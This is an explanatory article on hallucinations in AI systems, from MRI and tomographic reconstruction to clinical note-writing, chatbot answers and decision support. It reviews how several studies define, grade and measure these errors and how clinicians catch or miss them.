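Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, proposed a way to separate the errors that come from the prior from all the others. They divide the object into two parts, θ = θₘ + θ₀, where

θₘ = H⁺Hθ and θ₀ = θ − H⁺Hθ

The matrix H⁺, called a truncated pseudoinverse, reverses H as far as the noise allows. Some patterns affect the measurements so weakly that trying to recover them would mostly amplify noise, so H⁺ leaves them out. The measured part θₘ is therefore what the data can determine reliably, and the null part θ₀ is everything else. In the two-pixel example, H⁺ assigns half the sum to each pixel, so the truth splits into θₘ = (2, 2) and θ₀ = (1, −1).

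The first map compares the measured part of a reconstruction θ̂ with what the data alone would give:

measurement-space map = θ̂ₘ − H⁺g

Calculating this map does not require the true object. Values far from zero suggest that the prior has overridden the data, although Bhadra and colleagues caution that the two terms may also differ because they handle noise differently. A developer can prevent these errors by forcing the reconstruction to agree with the measurements, but that wouldn't help the surgeon, since (1, 3) already agrees with the measurement and its map is (0, 0).

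The second map covers the part that the data cannot determine:

null-space map = 1(θ̂₀) ⊙ (θ̂₀ − θ₀)

The bracket on the right is the error in the null part. 1(θ̂₀) equals 1 at each pixel where the reconstruction has a non-zero null part and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A method that adds nothing to the null part therefore cannot hallucinate there, however poor its image is. The map is (−2, 2) for the image (1, 3), (2, −2) for (5, −1), and (0, 0) for the even split. Because θ₀ comes from the true object, the map can be computed only in simulations or when someone has also made a complete scan.

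This defines a hallucination by its cause, regardless of plausibility. The impossible image (5, −1) counts as much as the convincing one, and so does a blur caused by a method assuming too much smoothness.

Neither map takes account of the task. Bhadra and colleagues add a third that does:

specific map = T(null-space map)

T is an image-processing step that keeps the structures relevant to a task and suppresses the rest. According to the paper, the choice of T should also depend on the observer, whether a person or a program, because the same structure affects different observers to different degrees.

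For the doctor who needs total uptake, T would add the two pixels of the map. This gives 0 for both (1, 3) and (5, −1), which is correct because neither image affects that task. For the surgeon, T would subtract the right pixel from the left, which gives −4 for (1, 3) and 4 for (5, −1). These errors are equally large, but only the first changes the operation, because it reverses the sign of the true difference between the halves, which is 2. So even a T that fits the task perfectly gives only the size and direction of the error in the relevant quantity. Whether the decision changes also depends on how close the patient was to the borderline.

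### The simulated brain scans

Bhadra and colleagues tested the maps on simulated brain MRI scans that used a third of the usual data. They say the simulated scanner was not meant to model a real one accurately. They also added random phase errors to the measurements, which the reconstruction methods did not account for, to imitate imperfect knowledge of the equipment.

They compared three methods, all now old. The first was a U-Net trained on 2,500 images of adult brains. The second, penalised least squares with total variation, needs no training and favours images with few abrupt changes. The third, deep image prior, fits an untrained network to each scan separately. The test set had 69 images of adult brains, similar to the U-Net's training data, and 69 images of children's brains, which came from a study of epilepsy surgery and were taken on different scanners.

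In one adult scan, all three reconstructions contained the same distinct false structure. An ordinary error map, which subtracts the truth from the reconstruction, highlighted it. The null-space map did not, because the structure came from the phase errors rather than the prior. A developer who saw only the error map might have tried to fix it by retraining the network. In one of the children's scans, the U-Net produced false structures that the other two methods did not, and the null-space map highlighted the region. Across the test set, the regions that the null-space maps highlighted tended to cluster in similar places, while those from the error maps were more scattered.

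The researchers then measured how closely the reconstructions matched the truth inside the regions the specific maps marked, on a scale where 1 means identical. For adults, the U-Net's median was 0.84, against 0.71 for total variation and 0.73 for deep image prior. For children, the medians were 0.75, 0.73 and 0.76. The U-Net lost nearly all of its advantage on the children, who were unlike the patients it was trained on, and it added the risk of invented structures.

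The T in this study removed the background, evened out the contrast, blurred the map slightly, kept the brightest 5% of values, and discarded any patch smaller than 100 pixels, about 0.1% of the image. Bhadra and colleagues call it a simplistic example and do not claim that it is optimal. It finds large coherent errors, which may matter for some detection tasks, but it does not take any particular disease into account. A false lesion of 80 pixels would disappear from the map even if it was the only thing the radiologist cared about. Because the 5% cut-off adapts to each map, even a very accurate reconstruction can have flagged regions. The study shows that the maps can separate errors by cause, but it does not attempt the harder job of designing a T for an actual diagnosis.

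### Testing whether an observer can do the task

An image can improve by most standards and get worse for a particular purpose. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* quotes a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, an AI program for reconstructing MRI scans. When radiographers used it to speed up scanning, image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, and equal to or better than the standard scan in 95.7% of sequences. But anatomical detail was worse in the hippocampus, the brainstem and the cerebellum, so the overall quality score is of little use to a doctor examining the hippocampus. The study also found artefacts in 84.8% of the accelerated sequences that were absent from the standard ones. In two patients, the new artefacts in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, and the doctors needed other images from the same examinations to rule it out. Many of the artefacts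 were presumably harmless, so 84.8% is not a rate of dangerous hallucinations.

Task-based assessment measures image quality by how well a given observer performs a given task with the images. The assessor chooses a task, an observer, a score and a set of cases with known answers. In one common design, the observer sees two images, only one of which contains a small signal, and has to pick that one. Guessing gives 50% correct answers.

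*Modeling human observer detection in undersampled magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) reconstruction* (2022) applied this design to conventional reconstruction methods, at a time when most MRI researchers judged images by average pixel error or a similarity score. In the preliminary human studies, adding prior assumptions about smoothness or sparsity did not greatly improve how well people found the signal. *Task-Based Assessment for Neural Networks* (2022) extended the approach to images from neural networks, again with human observers.

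People are slow and expensive observers, so researchers also use model observers, which are programs that perform the task. Some imitate human performance, including the one used in the 2022 study of conventional methods. It passes each image through a few filters, loosely modelled on early human vision, and decides from their outputs whether the signal is present. If such a program makes about as many mistakes as people do, a developer can use it to compare many settings and have human readers test only the final few. Model observers can also be neural networks, as in *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026).

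An ideal observer makes the best possible use of the available data. No reconstruction method can raise performance on a task above the ideal observer's score for the same data. If readers do better with an AI image than with a conventional one, the AI program has presented the existing information in a form they can use better. *Estimating Task-based Performance Bounds for Accelerated MRI Image Reconstruction Methods* (2025) trained a network to approximate an ideal observer that works directly on the raw measurements, before an image is reconstructed. The researchers used a diffusion model to generate realistic brains, placed signals at random locations, and varied how much data the simulated scanner collected.

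In the thyroid example, an ideal observer that knows only the total uptake and the 90% figure would always answer "left" and be right 90% of the time. No network could do better on average, however sharp its images. The same observer would always be right about the total uptake. The best achievable accuracy therefore depends on the task, even though the scanner and the patient are the same.

A model observer can show how often a decision goes wrong, which a specific map does not, but its result applies to only one task. Granstedt and colleagues note that doctors often use one image for several tasks, and that improving the image for one task may make it worse for another. They suggest evaluating reconstructions on several tasks, which will probably require larger datasets with diagnostic information.

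### Hallucinations that no method can avoid

A better network can reduce hallucinations, but *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (May 2026) proves that some will remain. It defines the feasible set of a measurement as all the realistic objects that could have produced it, given the noise. The diameter of this set is the distance between its two least similar members. A method hallucinates a detail if, given measurements of an object without that detail, it returns realistic images that are close to an object with it. A missing cyst also counts, because the healthy tissue shown in its place is a false detail.

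The theorem applies to methods that return only realistic images and meet at least one of two conditions. The first is that the output barely changes when the noise changes. The second is that the output agrees with the measurements and, if the method returns several images for one scan, they are all similar. For any size below half the diameter, every such method hallucinates a detail of that size on at least one feasible object.

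The proof uses the fact that when two very different objects fit the same data, no single image can be close to both. If uptake cannot be negative, the feasible set in the thyroid example runs from (0, 4) to (4, 0), with a diameter of √32, or about 5.7. Any image the method returns is therefore at least 2.8 from one of the two ends, and the even split (2, 2) achieves this minimum. But if the truth is (4, 0), the even split shows activity in a half of the gland that has none. This is a hallucination under the 2026 definition, provided that an evenly active gland is realistic. It is not one under the definition of Bhadra and colleagues, because the method added nothing to the null part.

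The unavoidable details that the paper calls small are small only relative to the diameter, so when the data are very incomplete, both the diameter and the details are large. A second result sets an upper limit by showing that a method whose images are realistic and agree with the data cannot hallucinate a detail larger than the greatest diameter of any feasible set. Both limits depend on the scanner, the noise and the range of realistic patients, so lowering them requires more or better measurements. Adding noise to the training data, a common way to make networks more stable, does not protect against these hallucinations. A method that returned a set of very different images for each scan would fall outside the theorem, but a doctor would then have to decide what to do with them.

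The theorem proves that such an object exists, but not how common it is. To test whether the invisible details could matter in practice, the researchers took brain scans from a public MRI dataset and pasted in details from other scans. They kept only the part of each detail that lies in the null space, so the simulated measurements, taken at eight times the normal speed, hardly changed. They then reconstructed the altered scans with a baseline U-Net that was supplied with the dataset and is now several years old. In four of their five examples, the altered scan looked realistic but the change did not appear in the reconstruction. They had added blood vessels, removed some, replaced a ventricle (a fluid-filled space in the brain) and added a pineal cyst. If the patient had really had the cyst, the reconstruction would not have shown it.

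The fifth example, a mass, affected the measurements enough that its null-space part no longer looked like the original, and any method that agrees with the data should show some trace of such a mass. Five hand-made examples cannot establish which abnormalities are generally safe, but they suggest that a fast scan might be adequate for finding one kind of abnormality and inadequate for another, even with the same program and patient.

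The researchers also swapped ventricles automatically to produce 2,000 pairs of scans with similar measurements, of which 1,686 passed their quality checks. The larger of the U-Net's two errors in each pair was rarely as low as the theoretical minimum, but it was of the same order of magnitude. This minimum is therefore a useful rough guide to this network's errors.

All these sizes depend on how one measures the distance between two images. The theorem permits measures that ignore part of the image, and the researchers mostly measured distance within a region of interest, because an average over the whole image can hide a small detail. Choosing a distance measure has much the same effect as choosing T. In the thyroid example, if distance means the difference in total uptake, the diameter is zero apart from noise, and no hallucination of significant size is possible. If it means the difference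 between left and right, the diameter is as large as it can be.

This is one reason *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* calls the boundary between a valid reconstruction and a hallucination context-dependent. A feature can also be reasonable under one prior and wrong under another, and the data do not show which prior suits the patient. The researchers expect experts to determine how large a difference must usually be to count as a hallucinated detail.

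### Synthetic patients and a program that uses them

The observer can also be a program. Hospitals often cannot share patient records, so researchers generate artificial ones meant to have the same statistical patterns and use them to train prognostic models, which predict outcomes such as death or readmission. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*, a validation study from August 2025, examined how many of these artificial records are hallucinated and whether the hallucinations make the models' predictions worse.

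The study defines a hallucination as a synthetic record that matches nobody in the population from which the training data came. This includes impossible patients, such as a woman with prostate cancer, and believable ones who do not exist. Plausibility is not part of the definition, and a single unmatched value makes the whole record a hallucination.

The researchers created 6,354 versions of 12 large health datasets, each with a different set of columns. They trained seven kinds of generator, from decision trees to neural networks, on each version, using 10,000 real records at a time. They then trained two kinds of prognostic model on the synthetic records and tested them on real patients left out of the generators' training data. The score was the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to one who did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

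The median hallucination rate was 99.1%, and rates ranged from 0.3% to 100%. In most comparisons, a higher rate had no significant effect on the predictions. The largest significant effect was a loss of 0.0002 in the score for each percentage point, or only 0.02 if the rate rose from zero to 100%.

The synthetic records were still not as good as real ones. When synthetic training data replaced real data, the median score of the tree-based prognostic model fell from 0.810 to 0.666 for the California hospital data, but only from 0.923 to 0.906 for a Canadian birth registry. The generators evidently lost something useful in some datasets, but the hallucination rate did not measure it.

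Part of the explanation is that the researchers varied the datasets by adding columns that the prediction did not need. The hallucination rate rose as the data became more complex, and much of the increase probably came from false combinations in these extra columns. The researchers suggest that hallucinations may mostly involve variables unrelated to the outcome, or values so rare that they hardly influence the model. If so, most of the errors would be like those that leave the total unchanged in the two-pixel example. The estimate of the effect also rests on only 19.71% of the trained generators, because the hallucination rate varied too little in the remaining datasets to analyse.

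The prognostic model uses every record it is given, including that of the woman with prostate cancer, and its predictions hardly get worse. The researchers still recommend checking for impossible records, because a clinician who noticed one might stop trusting the whole dataset. They suspect, but did not test, that other uses are more sensitive to such records, such as a clinical trial that compares each treated patient with a similar synthetic one.

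## Why is a false statement serious in one part of a clinical text and trivial in another?

A false statement in a clinical text does harm through the decisions that people base on it. In *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, Reiter gives the example of a summary that wrongly says the patient was vomiting. This error is serious because it could lead to the wrong care. In his second example, the summary wrongly says the patient's wife was vomiting, which probably won't affect the patient's care at all. A program that only compared the two summaries with the transcript would count one error in each.

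However, who is said to be vomiting is only a rough guide to severity, because the same false statement can be serious or trivial depending on what the doctor still has to decide. If the patient has stomach pain, a false report that his wife is vomiting suggests that the couple share an infection or ate the same bad meal, and the doctor may be slower to suspect appendicitis. If he has a sprained ankle instead, even a false report that he is vomiting himself may change nothing, unless the doctor was about to recommend ibuprofen, which can irritate the stomach.

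The place of a false statement in the text matters because readers use each part differently. Suppose a program inserts the word "penicillin" into a note although nobody mentioned it. In a list of past treatments, it is background that few people will read. In the plan, which tells colleagues and the patient what to do next, it may lead someone to prescribe the drug. Under allergies, it could keep doctors from using the drug for years.

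How much a false statement matters also depends on the kind of document. Someone is supposed to check a draft before anyone relies on it. A finished summary often replaces its source, so later readers have nothing to compare it with. A chatbot's answer may go straight to a patient, who can stop taking a tablet without asking anyone. Checking a draft makes it less likely that someone will accept an error and act on it, but it does not make the error less severe, because severity is the harm the error does if they do.

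### Where severity scales draw the line

Reiter objects that almost all academic work treats hallucination as yes-or-no, though he points to some exceptions. Moramarco and colleagues sort errors in consultation notes into critical ones, such as the vomiting patient, and non-critical ones, such as the vomiting wife. MQM, a method of evaluating machine translation, grades errors as major, minor or neutral. Schmidtová and colleagues grade errors in tourism texts by whether their business impact is high, medium or low. Business impact need not match the harm to the reader. A false claim that a hotel has step-free access might cost the company one refund but leave a guest in a wheelchair with nowhere to sleep.

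*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) classifies errors in notes that a language model writes from consultations. An error is major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected, and otherwise minor. This is a low bar for a major error, because "could" requires only a possibility, and a false symptom could change the diagnosis in a great many consultations. The classification also puts an error that leads to an unnecessary blood test in the same category as one that leads to a fatal dose.

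Asgari and colleagues separate such cases by grading the major errors again on a five-level scale based on the rules for medical devices. The grade depends on the injury or distress that might follow and the number of patients affected. One patient's death is "major", and several deaths are "catastrophic". A brief minor injury or an inconvenience is "minor" for one patient and "significant" for several. Since a consultation note normally concerns one patient, a single false sentence can hardly reach the top level. The word "major" also has two meanings. A hallucination that leads to an unnecessary blood test is major by the first test, because it changes the patient's management, but probably minor on the five-level scale.

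Nakano and Imura (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, adapted the two-level test for a hospital in Kyoto. They call an error major if, left uncorrected, it could cause problems in managing the patient, for example in planning rehabilitation or handing the patient over to another team. They dropped the five-level scale because they thought a rehabilitation summary was unlikely to lead to death or permanent disability. This is debatable, because their summaries cover swallowing, and a patient whose summary wrongly reports no difficulty could choke.

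Qin, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems*, graded answers to patients' questions about heart failure, using severity levels that depend on what a patient might do. A low-severity statement is imprecise or too general but unlikely to cause immediate harm. A moderate-severity statement could affect decisions such as those about medication or when to seek care, if the patient followed it without asking a clinician. A high-severity statement could encourage unsafe action, delay emergency care or contradict the core treatment in the guidelines.

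| Scale | Text | Levels | What decides the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moramarco and colleagues | Consultation notes | Critical, non-critical | Effect on the patient's care |
| MQM | Translations | Major, minor, neutral | Severity of the translation error |
| Schmidtová and colleagues | Tourism texts | High, medium, low | Impact on the business |
| Asgari and colleagues, first scale | Consultation notes | Major, minor | Whether the error could change diagnosis or management |
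| Asgari and colleagues, second scale | Consultation notes | Catastrophic, major, considerable, significant, minor | Injury or distress, and number of patients |
| Nakano and Imura | Discharge summaries | Major, minor | Whether the error could cause problems in managing the patient |
| Qin and colleagues | Answers to patients | High, moderate, low | What a patient might do |

Researchers seldom use such a scale. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients. The reported hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. Without severity levels, nobody can tell whether a program at the upper end of this range endangers patients or mostly makes trivial mistakes. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a framework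 for generated clinical text based on FMECA (failure mode, effects and criticality analysis), an engineering method that ranks possible failures by their consequences and likelihood.

### Where the false sentences were

The 1.47% rate comes from Asgari and colleagues, who used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so their results describe an outdated model. In each of 18 experiments, they varied the instructions or the workflow and produced notes for 25 transcripts of primary care consultations, for a total of 450 notes. Two doctors compared every sentence with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The researchers counted a sentence as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it, whether or not a reader would believe it.

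Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) were hallucinations by this definition, and 84 of those (44%) were major. Major hallucinations therefore made up 0.65% of all sentences. The average note had 29 sentences, so there was roughly one major hallucination for every five notes.

Asgari and colleagues write that major hallucinations were most common in the plan (21%), the assessment (10.5%) and the symptoms section (5.2%). These percentages match 40, 20 and 10 of all 191 hallucinations, whereas no whole number out of the 84 major ones gives 10.5% or 5.2%. If those 70 sentences were all major, as the wording implies, nearly half of the major hallucinations were in the plan. But the paper's discussion gives about the same figure, 20%, as the plan's share of all hallucinations, so the number of major ones in the plan is uncertain. We also can't conclude that the model was more likely to go wrong in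 the plan than elsewhere, because that would require dividing the number of false sentences in each section by the total number of sentences there.

The type of error is related to where it appears in the note. Of the 191 errors, 82 were fabrications and 56 were negations, which contradict what someone said in the consultation. Both types appeared mostly in the plan. The other 53 were contextual errors or false claims about causes. Asgari and colleagues consider negations the most worrying type because a reader who was not at the consultation may be unable to tell which version is true. If the doctor told the patient to keep taking a drug but the note records an instruction to stop, that instruction will look ordinary to the next doctor.

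The 1.47% is an average over very different workflows. In one experiment, the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. The 25 notes written this way contained 25 major and 29 minor hallucinations, more than a quarter of the study's total, and the researchers rejected the method. Their two best experiments produced one and two major hallucinations, each in 25 notes. The average therefore does not describe any program that a hospital would use. The 450 notes also cover far fewer than 450 consultations, because the researchers reused transcripts to compare experiments. According to the preprint, *A Framework to Assess Clinical Safety and Hallucination Rates of LLMs* (2024), all the authors work at Tortus AI, and some of the prompts they tested came from the company's product.

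Reiter argues that a system that hallucinates more may still be better if fewer of its hallucinations cause harm. Asgari and colleagues faced a similar choice when a revised prompt produced slightly more hallucinations than their original one, most of them minor, but fewer major and minor omissions. If they had considered only the number of hallucinations, they would have kept the original prompt.

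Omissions can change the ranking again. The model omitted 1,712 relevant transcript sentences, and 286 of these omissions were major. Hallucinations were more likely to be major than omissions were (44% against 16.7%), but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. Of the two best experiments, one had a single major hallucination and ten major omissions, while the other had two major hallucinations and no major omissions. The second is probably safer for patients, although counting only hallucinations would favor the first.

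### Nineteen errors in Kyoto

The Japanese study shows how the same test works on discharge summaries. Nakano and Imura examined 11 drafts that a commercial service, Ubie, had written from hospital records. Ubie does not disclose which model it uses. Nine drafts contained at least one error. There were 19 hallucinations, again defined by comparison with the source, and one omission. Ten of the hallucinations were major.

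Of the 19 hallucinations, 12 were contextual, which here mostly meant that the draft presented old information as current, such as an earlier test value or the amount of help the patient used to need. A walking score from the first week would be correct in the account of the patient's progress but wrong in the section on physical function at discharge. The therapist who takes over might then plan exercises that are too easy or, if the patient has got worse, let them walk without the support they need. The physical function section had the most hallucinations (nine), followed by comorbidities and disease names with four each.

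Five of the six fabrications were major, compared with five of the 12 contextual errors. The fabrications included illnesses the patient did not have and unsupported diagnoses that the program had inferred from symptoms. An invented illness plausibly does more harm than an outdated score, but the sample is much too small to establish this. The 95% confidence interval for the share of fabrications that are major runs from about 44% to 97%. If the raters had judged one fewer fabrication to be major, the share would have fallen from 83% to 67%. If fabrications and contextual errors were equally likely to be major, chance would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction about 12% of the time.

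Even these calculations are too optimistic because they treat the errors as independent, when eight of the 19 hallucinations came from two patients. The two raters were also the study's authors, and they settled disagreements between themselves. The overall share of major errors, 53%, is close to the 44% that Asgari and colleagues found, but its confidence interval runs from 32% to 73%. Nakano and Imura warn against comparing the figures directly because the language, source material and model all differed.

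The responsible therapist had to check each draft before the hospital released it, and chose comorbidities from a list of candidates that the program offered. The median time to complete a summary, including these checks, was 10 minutes, compared with 23 minutes before the hospital introduced the program. The 10 major errors in the drafts are therefore an estimate of what could go wrong without a check. The count doesn't show how many errors remained in the finished summaries, which matters more to patients.

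Nakano and Imura recommend that therapists verify the whole text but concentrate on the high-risk sections. This is sensible, although the list of those sections should be based on more than 11 drafts. A hospital could also identify high-risk sections by the decisions that depend on them, which it knows before counting any errors.

### Leaving trivial errors out of the count

Severity can also be part of the definition of a hallucination. Qin and colleagues put 108 questions about heart failure to four chatbots between 1 and 5 August 2025 and compared the answers with clinical guidelines and other evidence. A false statement counted as a hallucination only if it was "clinically meaningful". The wrong year for a guideline would presumably not count, but a claim that salt substitutes are safe for everyone with heart failure would, because many contain potassium, which can be dangerous in combination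 with some heart drugs.

DeepSeek had at least one such statement in 6 of its 108 answers (5.6%), ChatGPT in 8 (7.4%), Copilot in 10 (9.3%) and Perplexity in 16 (14.8%). Copilot and Perplexity searched the web and the other two did not, so the comparison is between whole products under particular settings, and all four have probably changed since.

The definition has an obvious advantage for patient education, since a table of trivial slips would not help anyone choose a chatbot. But it makes the rates hard to compare with those of other studies. If Asgari and colleagues had counted only major hallucinations, their rate would have been 0.65% instead of 1.47%, with the same model and the same notes. The unit matters even more. Qin and colleagues count answers that contain at least one hallucination, whereas Asgari and colleagues count sentences. If 1.47% of sentences are false and the errors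 are independent, the share of 29-sentence notes with at least one false sentence is

1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 0.35

or 35%. For major hallucinations alone, it is about 17%. Errors tend to cluster, so the true shares are probably lower, but a rate of 1.47% per sentence is clearly not six times better than a rate of 9% per answer.

A definition that counts only serious errors also discards information. Two reviewers with training in cardiovascular surgery decided which of the chatbots' statements were clinically meaningful, and a senior cardiologist settled any disagreements they could not resolve. A group with a different use in mind, such as training nurses, might want to draw the line elsewhere. It could do so if the count included every error with its severity, but it cannot recover errors that nobody recorded. This is a good reason to keep severity separate from the definition, as Granstedt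 and colleagues do when they divide hallucinations into impactful and benign. Evaluators can then decide how much weight to give each level in a final score.

### How a harmless error becomes serious

The severity of a false statement can change after someone has judged it. Suppose the patient with the sprained ankle comes back three days later with stomach pain, and a program summarizes his record. The false statement that his wife was vomiting was harmless on the first visit, but now it looks like evidence for an infection. As an invented example, the new summary has a 0.3 probability of repeating the statement. If it does, the doctor has a 0.2 probability of relying on it, and the resulting delay in treating appendicitis is a loss of 10 units. The statement's expected loss is now 0.3 × 0.2 × 10, or 0.6, compared with close to zero on the first visit.

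*MedBench v5* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models repeat and reuse their own unsupported claims over several turns of a conversation. It uses eight versions of each of 90 clinical cases. Some versions leave out key evidence such as laboratory results, some add a contradictory statement, some release evidence only in later turns, and others combine these changes. At each turn, a second model lists the factual claims in the answer and marks those that the information released so far does not support. Ding and colleagues call these claims hallucinations, whether or not a reader would find them convincing.

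Two of their measures concern what happens to such a claim afterwards:

persistence = unsupported claims that reappear in later turns ÷ unsupported claims introduced

reuse = times the model bases later reasoning on an unsupported claim ÷ opportunities to do so

If a model introduces ten unsupported claims and three come up again, persistence is 0.3. Reuse is more dangerous than persistence because the model then draws conclusions from the claim. Repeating that a patient's wife is vomiting adds no conclusion, but writing "an infection is likely, since his wife is also ill" can change his treatment.

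The table compares the unaltered cases with those in which some evidence was missing and some arrived late. The cases come from three parts of the benchmark, which cover text, images with text, and agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps).

| Cases | Model | New unsupported claims | Persistence | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.09 → 0.11 | 0.10 → 0.20 | 0.07 → 0.08 |
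| Text | Qwen3.7-Max | 0.10 → 0.11 | 0.19 → 0.30 | 0.12 → 0.13 |
| Text | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.10 → 0.12 | 0.12 → 0.23 | 0.08 → 0.17 |
| Images | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.13 → 0.17 | 0.11 → 0.35 | 0.06 → 0.20 |
| Images | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.14 → 0.20 | 0.11 → 0.39 | 0.11 → 0.34 |
| Images | GPT-5.5 | 0.05 → 0.12 | 0.05 → 0.33 | 0.05 → 0.20 |
| Agents | Kimi K2.6 | 0.17 → 0.17 | 0.24 → 0.37 | 0.21 → 0.16 |
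| Agents | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.16 → 0.16 | 0.23 → 0.39 | 0.10 → 0.17 |
| Agents | Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.19 → 0.21 | 0.25 → 0.37 | 0.27 → 0.19 |

Persistence rose in all nine comparisons, usually by much more than the share of new unsupported (non-numerical) claims. A test of only the first answer would have missed most of this change. The results for reuse are less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. Reuse rose sharply in the image cases, but hardly changed for two models in the text cases and fell for two in the agent cases. The share of unsupported items in the evidence for the final conclusion never rose by more than 0.04, so many of the persistent claims apparently did not affect the diagnosis.

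When Ding and colleagues added an openly contradictory statement and changed nothing else, reuse fell in seven of the nine comparisons. Detecting a conflict may make a model less likely to rely on its other assumptions. A false statement about a patient's wife is unlikely to have this effect, because the record seldom contains anything that contradicts it.

These figures are rough. The image results come from only 15 cases, and a model assigned all the labels. Ding and colleagues found weak agreement between the benchmark's automatic scores for answers and human ratings, and their comparison did not cover the persistence and reuse labels. The two measures also give every unsupported claim the same weight, so they show that models carry errors forward but not how often a trivial error becomes dangerous. To find that out, researchers would have to grade each claim's severity when it first appears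 and again at every later decision that uses it.

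## When do clinicians miss an error or disagree about it?

Clinicians who read the same false statement can differ in whether they notice it, whether they call it a hallucination, and whether they think it could harm the patient. Suppose a summary lists a blood thinner that nobody prescribed, and the patient has an irregular heartbeat, a common reason to prescribe one. One doctor reads past the entry. Another notices that nobody prescribed the drug but considers the entry a reasonable guess. A third calls it a hallucination but isn't worried, because a pharmacist will check the list before any operation. If researchers asked only how many hallucinations each doctor found, they would record zero, zero and one, and could not tell that the second doctor had noticed the missing prescription while the first had not.

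### Errors that get past the reader

Most evaluations of clinical text reveal little about what clinicians miss in practice, because the raters receive the reference along with the output. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), seven general practitioners judged summaries of 70 simulated patient records and could check them against the full record. Clinicians took a median of 7 minutes and 8 seconds to read a record before summarising it. A standard appointment in British general practice lasts 10 minutes, and a summary is meant to save the doctor from reading the record. The number of errors such raters find is therefore a better guide to how many exist than to how many a working doctor would catch.

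To measure how often clinicians miss errors, researchers need to know where the errors are before the clinician starts reading, for instance by planting them, and then record what the clinician does. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 American studies of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, most of which used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The common measures were accuracy, empathy, time and how often clinicians used the drafts, but not the share of wrong drafts that a clinician would send. In one of the studies, about 7% of GPT-4's replies to invented messages from cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death, but this was measured before anyone corrected the drafts.

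Clinicians in the live pilots did not use most of the drafts. Average use was no higher than 20%, and in one pilot clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. Low use limits the harm from wrong drafts, but a doctor who shortens a draft and softens its tone may still leave an error in.

*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026; not the group that proposed declaring a reference world) comes closer to measuring misses. Two junior pharmacists reviewed 213 prescriptions written at a Chinese teaching hospital in October and November 2025. For each prescription, one pharmacist worked alone and the other saw alerts from Qwen3-14B. This small open model ran on the hospital's own server and was given text from the drugs' package inserts. Two supervising pharmacists had independently decided which prescriptions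 were inappropriate, and a deputy chief pharmacist settled their disagreements.

The experts considered 62 prescriptions inappropriate. The junior pharmacists found 34 of these (55%) when working alone and 61 (98%) with the model's alerts. The model flagged all 62, but also 15 prescriptions that the experts considered appropriate. The pharmacists rejected ten of these false alerts and accepted five (33%, 95% confidence interval 15% to 58%).

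Even this figure is correct only if the experts were right. When they reviewed prescriptions that they had passed but that had been flagged, they decided that three were inappropriate. The pharmacists with AI support had flagged all three, so three of the five "false" alerts they accepted were correct. That leaves two accepted out of 12, or 0.17. The experts were no longer blinded during this review, which may have influenced them, but the estimate is still not firm, because changing three verdicts halved it.

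The alerts also cut the average review time from 2.33 to 1.12 minutes per prescription. The pharmacists were more accurate too, so there is no sign that speed made them careless. But the model flagged all 62 problems, so the pharmacists never had to find one it had missed. Liu and colleagues warn that busy pharmacists may check unflagged prescriptions less carefully, and their data can't show how many problems would then get through.

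### Following bad advice or keeping one's own plan

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, examined advice that clinicians received while treating real patients. The study took place in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi between July and September 2024 and used GPT-4o, so the results are dated. Most of the staff were clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. Clinicians could press a button to get the model's comments on their notes. Kenyan doctors later reviewed 1,469 of these consultations, comparing the notes before and after the advice.

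The reviewers judged that 115 of the model's responses (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation. Clinicians appeared to have adopted the recommendation fully in 25 of these cases and partly in another 42, or 58% in total. The researchers calculate that clinicians acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice, and conclude that clinicians were much more likely to follow harmful guidance. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed as a result.

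The comparison is less alarming than it sounds, because clinicians made no change in response to the model in 62% of all consultations. When Agweyu and colleagues audited the harmful recommendations that reviewers had rated as major, most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who never read the response would count as having adopted that recommendation, and as having rejected any helpful advice that called for a change. Some of the gap between 58% and 22% could therefore come from clinicians keeping their original plans. That can't explain all of it, since in one case a clinician followed the model's advice and prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic. But the 58% is not an acceptance rate in the same sense as in the blood thinner example, where the error came from the program alone.

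Clinicians' trust in the tool may have affected both figures. In a parallel study, clinicians at the same clinics said they lost confidence in the tool when its answers did not suit local conditions. Agweyu and colleagues think this is one reason why, in 362 consultations, clinicians continued with a potentially harmful plan although the tool had offered helpful guidance. If so, an obvious error can harm patients indirectly, by making clinicians less willing to consider the tool's advice when it is correct.

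Neither the Kenyan nor the Chinese researchers varied how much time clinicians had or how much reason they had to trust the program. Oliveira and colleagues found that people accepted well-formed wrong answers more often as tasks became denser. This suggests that pressure matters, but their evaluators were not clinicians treating patients.

### Reasonable inferences

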